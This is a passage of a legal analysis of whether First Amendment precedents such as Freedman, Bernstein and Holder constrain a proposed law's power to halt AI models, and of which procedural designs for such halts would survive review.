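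*Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) is closer to AI because it concerned software and export controls. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish the code online. A federal appeals panel in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. It held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be speech, and that the licensing rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal.

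The decision has little formal weight. The full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any new ruling. Other appeals courts have agreed that code can be speech but have let the government regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, an appeals court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs.

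### Whether a model is speech

The case for protecting open weights as speech starts with the developer publishing them. Researchers download the weights, study them and share altered versions, much as cryptographers shared Snuffle. Mark and Scher nonetheless doubt that the weights themselves are speech. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, because people read and discuss them. But nobody can read billions of parameters as an argument, and they serve as instructions for a machine rather than a person.

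Those who argue that the Constitution allows a ban on downloading a language model acknowledge the obvious objection that the model produces language. A program that unlocks a DVD does one mechanical task, while a language model writes essays, jokes and political speeches. Banning downloads takes away a means of expression, even if the file itself expresses nothing. A judge could reasonably uphold the ban or strike it down.

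Hosted access raises a different question because customers receive the model's answers but never its weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text a person produces with a model, as an extension of that person's speech, but not the model as a speaker in its own right. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom they cite, stresses that readers have rights too. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its authors have no First Amendment rights. Another law professor, Peter Salib, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, largely because no person intends to say what the model produces.

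In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. At an early stage of the case, in May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, as the companies had argued. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. This is one trial judge's preliminary view, but it shows that a court can apply product law to a chatbot without first deciding whether its output is speech.

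A company's free-speech claim is weakest when it uses a model only internally, such as to write its own software or manage its servers, because that use has no audience. Researchers might object that a halt prevents them from studying the model and publishing what they find, but the government could answer that they remain free to write about the model.

Even if all three uses involve speech, the reason for the halt affects how strictly judges examine it. A rule aimed at what people say must normally pass strict scrutiny, which means the government needs a compelling reason and must restrict little more speech than necessary. A rule with another aim faces a milder test. The Supreme Court applied the milder test when it upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, because Congress was worried about China collecting users' data. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech.

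Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act probably includes both conduct-based and content-based reasons for halting a model. A model that broke into a power company's network would be halted for its conduct, while one that would tell a user how to grow a dangerous virus would be halted for content, since the danger lies in the answer. Mark and Scher hope judges will see safety tests as checks on conduct, but concede that the tests consist mostly of text and that bioweapon instructions would still be speech. They advise lawmakers to assume strong First Amendment protection, and this advice carries some weight because they support restricting dangerous models.

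Such a halt could still survive a constitutional challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proof that an attack was imminent. Detailed help with a weapon seems easier to forbid than lessons in negotiation. But *Holder* concerned people who worked directly with known terrorist groups, while a halt on a model cuts off millions of users who have done nothing wrong.

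### Which halts would survive as limits on speech

If *Freedman* applied in full, section 8 would probably fail, because the developer has to sue and the model can stay suspended for as long as the judge takes. The bill's instruction to judges to hurry would probably not be enough. In the customs case, the U.S. Supreme Court found similar instructions to act "immediately" and "without delay" too vague to serve as time limits.

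The Court might still add deadlines to section 8, as it did to the customs law. It could not easily make the government start the lawsuit, though, because the bill clearly leaves that to the developer. *Blount* suggests that judges would refuse to rewrite the bill that much. The standard of review is also a problem, because *Freedman* requires the censor to prove its case to a judge, whereas under section 8 the judge would ask only whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable.

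The bill's exception for constitutional claims would allow a *Freedman* challenge within days. It may not cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid law to punish a critic, the kind of claim Anthropic successfully made against the Pentagon in San Francisco. Such a claim works even if a model is only a product, because officials are punishing the company's own speech. A judge might hear the case anyway, because in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) the Supreme Court required very clear wording before reading a law to bar constitutional claims. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

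A lapse rule can satisfy *Freedman* if it sets short deadlines for the agency to sue and for the court to rule. A rule that required the agency to sue by day 14 and win a ruling by day 74 would match the time limits in the customs case. A rule copied from the Clean Air Act would be riskier because the agency could wait 60 days before suing, longer than the period the Court rejected for Chicago's film censors. A rule like Britain's food law, which sets no deadline for the court, would not assure a prompt decision. The provisional remedies in Anthropic's June framework would fit *Freedman* well if the "set period" were short and only a court ruling could extend it.

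A court-only rule is constitutionally the safest of the three, because the government has to sue and get a judge's order before a product is suspended. Judges would still have to apply the demanding tests for restricting speech, and *The Progressive* case shows that a court's temporary order can also last for months.

Orders issued without notice to the developer would be harder to defend. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a ten-day order against a white supremacist rally because officials had obtained it without trying to notify the organisers. A developer could cite that case if a judge forbade it, without notice, to publish open weights. The government would have a better reason for not giving notice than the officials in *Carroll* had, since a warning might prompt the developer to publish at once, but it would need evidence that this developer was likely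 to do so. It should also ask for a hearing within days.

A waiting period can also be constitutional, because *Freedman* did not forbid states to require that films be submitted for review before they are shown. The reviewer would have to clear the model or go to court within a fixed time. A rule that keeps a model off the market until its test is finished, as in the compulsory stage of Demis Hassabis's plan, would fail for the same reason as Maryland's film law.

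Congress could prepare for either answer by writing two procedures into the same bill. The Secretary's order would normally stand during review. If a court found that the order restricted protected speech, the Secretary would have 14 days to ask a judge to confirm it, and the order would lapse unless the judge ruled within another 60 days. Because the bill would authorise the government to sue, judges would not face the problem that led the Supreme Court to strike down the postal law in *Blount*.
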